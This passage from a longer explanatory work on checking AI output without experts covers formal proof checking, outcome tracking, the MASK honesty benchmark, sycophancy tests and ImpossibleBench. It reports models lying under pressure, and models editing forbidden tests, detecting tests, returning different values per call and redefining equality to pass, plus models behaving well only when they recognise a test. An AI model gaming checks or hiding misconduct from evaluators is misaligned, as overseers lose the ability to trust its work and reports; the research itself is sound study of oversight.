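A program can check each proposed solution to Epoch AI's *Open Problems*, so no critics or experts are needed. Supervisors have a few other sources of truth that stay reliable as models improve. They can wait to see what happens, compare what a model says in different conversations, or set tasks that nobody can complete honestly.

### How a small checker verifies a long proof

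On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and had no accompanying paper. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

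This was possible because a Lean proof spells out every step, including the rule it follows and the earlier results it uses. Suppose a proof has already established that *n* is divisible by 4, and that every number divisible by 4 is even. The next step may conclude that *n* is even. To check this step, a program only has to confirm that the condition in the second result matches the first result. The check doesn't depend on why the conclusion is useful. A small program called the *kernel* checks the whole proof this way. The work depends on how long the proof is and how much computation it contains, not on how hard the proof was to find. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one checker verified the 1.47 million definitions and theorems behind the proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

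The kernel itself could have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers in 2026, once AI models became good at finding them. An AI could in principle exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, although Breitner has not seen one try without being asked. The main defense is to run several checkers that different people wrote in different programming languages, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Two of these checkers come with a proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false theorem. The checkers read an export containing only the proof data, so malicious code in the original files cannot interfere with the check.

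Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, and so did Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Claude therefore helped check its own proof, but the result comes from the checkers, and Rubinstein published the scripts so that anyone can repeat the run. He also checked a rewritten version of only 76,000 lines, and all six kernels he used accepted it.

### Whether the theorem says what people meant

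A checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to confirm that the statement means what they think it means. For the Riemann hypothesis, this is fairly easy. Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, states in one line that for every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0 and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is ½. Experts had vetted this line and the definition of ζ before the proof existed. The Lean and Mathlib communities put the statement in a separate file that doesn't use Alpöge's code, and two independent tools confirmed that this was the theorem he had proved.

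It is easy to make small mistakes in a formal statement, though. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when *n* is at least 3. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false. The mistake is harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement too weak is worse. If the formal version covered only *n* = 3, a correct proof would pass every check but establish much less than readers believed.

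Buzzard's other examples show how much reading this can take. The AI company Axiom has produced a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The meaning of its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them written by AI. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions carefully, and he considers the proof's existence by far the best evidence that the statement is right. In October 2026, OpenAI released several hundred mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed so.

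The verdict also comes without an explanation of the proof. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, still a draft in late November, reduced the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other statements and proved none of them outright.

#### Proofs about software

Theorems about what programs do are more useful for alignment. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

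EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the theorems cover 239 small test programs that call the libraries. Each theorem states that the program exits normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes. Proving this for all 239 programs does not prove that the libraries are secure. Each theorem also assumes a mathematical model of the RISC-V processor and of Linux. If the real processor or operating system behaves differently, the theorem is still true but may not apply.

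Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified". Anthropic and Theorem proved facts about the compiled program, so we don't have to trust the compiler, but we still have to trust the models of the machine and of Linux. Keles also expects proofs to help less the closer software gets to its users. A database has a fairly exact definition of correct behavior, but nobody can write a formula for a good user interface.

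Some of the remaining work can be automated. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool for translating programs from Rocq, another proof language, into Lean. The tool uses the original program to derive the theorem that a correct translation must satisfy, so nobody has to write one for each task. This works because the original defines what the translation should do. If the original has a mistake, a faithful translation will have it too.

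Such proofs would be valuable to the company with the AI code reviewer. However capable or dishonest a model was, it could not get a proof checker to accept a change that crashes. But a change that secretly copies customer data to a stranger could also exit normally on every input. A formal proof establishes that a program has the properties people wrote down. It doesn't cover properties that nobody thought of or the intentions of whoever wrote the code.

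### Waiting for the outcome

Some answers can be checked against real-world outcomes, even by people less capable than the model. An election result shows whether a forecast was accurate, and a laboratory experiment can show whether a molecule the model designed binds to its target. Outcomes can also show whether a plan had its promised effect, but they don't show why the model recommended it or whether the model told its supervisors everything it knew.

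One outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because an event that a good forecaster rates 90% likely will fail to happen one time in ten. Suppose one model's average squared error is 0.01 lower than another's, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.1 across questions. The company needs about 400 independent questions for the advantage to reach two standard errors. If the questions take two years to resolve, the company will probably have replaced both models before it learns which was better.

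Rare events are harder still. To be 95% confident that a model causes a certain accident less than once in 10,000 uses, a team has to observe about 30,000 uses without one:

(1 − 1/10,000)³⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

This calculation is also valid only if the observed uses resemble the later ones. A model that misbehaves only when the stakes are high enough might pass all 30,000. If the first accident is irreversible, its outcome comes too late to help.

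Some outcomes also can't be observed because of the decision itself. Suppose the code reviewer approves 900 of 1,000 changes and 9 of these cause visible damage. The company knows that at least 1% of the approved changes were unsafe. It doesn't know how many of the 100 rejected changes were harmless, because nobody ran them. A reviewer that rejected every change would cause no visible damage, however many harmless changes it blocked. The bail decisions discussed earlier have the same problem, since a court never learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

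### Comparing a model with itself

A supervisor who can't tell whether a statement is true may still be able to tell whether the model believes it. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built the honesty test that includes the secret-agent prompt described earlier. It works like this:

1. A prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, for instance by asking it for a press statement. The researchers record its statement S.
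2. In separate conversations without this pressure, they ask the model about the same fact three times, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, they count as its belief B.
3. Another language model reads all the answers and converts each into a definite value, such as "the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%".
4. If S and B are both definite and differ, the model has lied.

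The true poverty rate was 11.4%, but the honesty score doesn't use that figure. A model that believes the rate was below 5% and says so is honest but wrong. Ren and colleagues score that mistake separately, as accuracy, by comparing B with the truth.

The test covered 30 models from early 2025 or before. Among the ten models listed, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. The honesty score is one minus this share, so avoiding a question counts as much as answering it honestly. No model was openly honest in more than 46% of cases, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have evaded, refused or shown no clear belief in at least 27%.

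This test almost works without an answer key. The researchers knew the true answer to every question and used only verifiable facts, because they wanted prompts that would tempt a model to say something false. In one of the six kinds of prompt, the researchers supply the facts in the instructions. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that these cases don't need questions about the model's beliefs, so the test compares the model's answers with the planted facts. Converting answers into values also requires a reader who understands them. When Ren and colleagues labeled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time.

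A more basic limit is that B is only another statement by the model. MASK measures whether pressure makes a model contradict what it says elsewhere, so it catches opportunistic lies but gives a perfect score to a model that tells the same lie in the neutral conversations. It can also count role-play as a lie, because a model may treat the prompt as fiction, as Gemini did when it played the secret agent.

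#### Changing only the user's opinion

Tests for sycophancy can use the same idea. The researchers ask one question in two separate conversations that differ only in what the user claims to believe, and compute

effect of the user's opinion = P(answer A | user favors A) − P(answer A | user favors B).

If a model answers A 70% of the time to users who favor A and 45% of the time to users who favor B, the effect of the user's view is 25 percentage points. Repeating each conversation many times averages out the randomness in the model's answers. The calculation doesn't require knowing the right answer, so it also works for political questions that may not have one. Ren and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Perez and others in which models changed their answers to appeal to different audiences.

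Other sycophancy tests need an answer key. Some measure how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects, and others measure how often it accepts a mistaken belief. Scoring either kind requires someone who knows which answers are correct. The benchmarks that Anthropic's agents used in August 2026 were of the second kind.

An effect of zero shows only that the user's opinion made no difference, so a model that tells everyone the same falsehood passes. An effect above zero isn't always a fault, because a good adviser should take the user's opinion into account if the user is an engineer who has inspected the bridge. To say how much influence is too much, researchers need to know how often such users are right, which requires some of the correct answers the test was meant to do without.

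### Tasks that nobody can complete honestly

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures cheating by making honest success impossible. It takes programming tasks that come with a written description and automatic tests, then changes the tests so that they contradict the description. The *one-off* version changes one expected result, for example from f(2) = 4 to f(2) = 5. The *conflicting* version keeps the original test and adds the contradictory one. The model is instructed to follow the description, so if the tests pass, it must have found a way around them.

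Some models edited the tests although the instructions forbade it. Others wrote code that detected the test, or that counted the test's calls and returned 4 on the first and 5 on the second. GPT-5 also redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded.

The rates depended heavily on the instructions. All the figures below are for conflicting tests. The larger tasks involve fixing bugs in real software projects with many files.

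| Tasks and instructions | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks, told only to follow the description and leave the tests alone | over 85% | over 85% |
| Short tasks, told to stop and report faulty tests | 1% | 33% |
| Larger tasks, similar strict instructions | 54% | 49% |
| Larger tasks, with a command for handing the task to a person | 9% | 12% |

The handover command helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero for all models, but it also made them worse at the ordinary tasks, which were possible to solve.

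The one-off version requires someone to know that 4 was right, since otherwise the changed test might be the correct one. The conflicting version doesn't need an answer key, because no honest function returns both 4 and 5 for the same input. Researchers could therefore build conflicting tasks in areas where nobody knows the right output. In practice, Zhong and colleagues had a language model change the tests, and on the larger tasks they checked that the known correct solution failed the new ones. This check removed 8.8% of the one-off tasks and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They could not run it on the short tasks because they had no standard solutions for them.

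ImpossibleBench measures whether a model will break explicit instructions to get a better score. It misses attempts to cheat that fail, since only a pass counts. It also says little about sabotage or other misconduct that doesn't raise a test score. And a capable model may notice that a task is impossible and suspect an experiment. If a model recognizes a share *g* of the planted tasks and behaves well on those, while cheating on a share *c* of the rest, the researchers will observe

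cheating rate = (1 − g) · c.

A model that cheats 40% of the time, but recognizes three quarters of the tasks as tests and doesn't cheat on those, will appear to cheat 10% of the time. The researchers can't measure *g* by asking the model, because a model that hides its cheating might also deny recognizing the tests.

### From checkable tasks to the rest

Most of what a company wants from an AI adviser cannot be checked with a proof checker or against an early outcome. One hope is that good results on checkable tasks will justify trust on other tasks. A model's behavior on checkable tasks might predict its behavior on the others, or training on checkable tasks might improve it.

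Most results on whether one test predicts behavior on another are discouraging. Ren and colleagues compared 27 models and found that accuracy rose strongly with the amount of computation used in training (a correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). Accuracy on factual questions is therefore no sign that a model will be honest under pressure. Even rates of the same kind of misconduct differed between two sets of programming tasks. With one-off tests, GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of the short tasks and 76% of the larger ones. Testing only the short tasks would have badly underestimated cheating on the larger ones, although the larger tasks also gave the model more tools, which may explain part of the difference.

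Oversight methods can also work well on some tasks and poorly on others. When Zhong and colleagues had language models look for cheating in records of successful cheating, the models caught 86 to 89% of it on the short tasks but only 42 to 65% on the larger ones. Peer prediction scores tracked accuracy well in mathematics but hardly at all in the humanities, so a supervisor who validated the method on mathematics and then applied it to history would have relied on scores that were mostly noise.

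The evidence from training is more encouraging. The best method from Anthropic's April study carried over from chat preferences to mathematics, and the August study's training methods for ten known faults also improved behavior in open-ended conversations. The August result is the most relevant supporting evidence because such conversations have no answer key. In a smaller example, training a model on resolved forecasts also made it more consistent.

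In the same experiments, however, the April agents' method for Claude Sonnet 4 brought no measurable gain, and the August agents that optimized a single benchmark did not find methods that generalized. Studies of easy-to-hard training also disagree about how far its benefits reach. Even with a strict program verifier as their reward, models have learned to exploit weak specifications instead of writing the program that the task described. A model's score on checkable work may therefore improve because of a habit that would do harm where nobody is checking.

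These results favor training on many kinds of checkable task and testing on kinds that the developers held back. But they don't show whether good behavior transfers to tasks that no available judge can assess. The August study found improved behavior in open-ended conversations, which were hard to score mechanically, but it needed a judge model that could recognize the ten faults. To score transfer to tasks beyond any available judge, researchers would have to wait for outcomes or use one of the partial tests above.

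Supervisors can also try to make more of the task checkable, which requires no assumption about transfer. The code-review company could require a proof that each change will not cause a crash, so the AI reviewer would not have to judge that. It could also require a proof that the change will not leak customer data, if someone specified exactly which data may go where. The reviewer would still have to judge whether the change does what the customers need, and the company would have to decide how far to trust that judgment.
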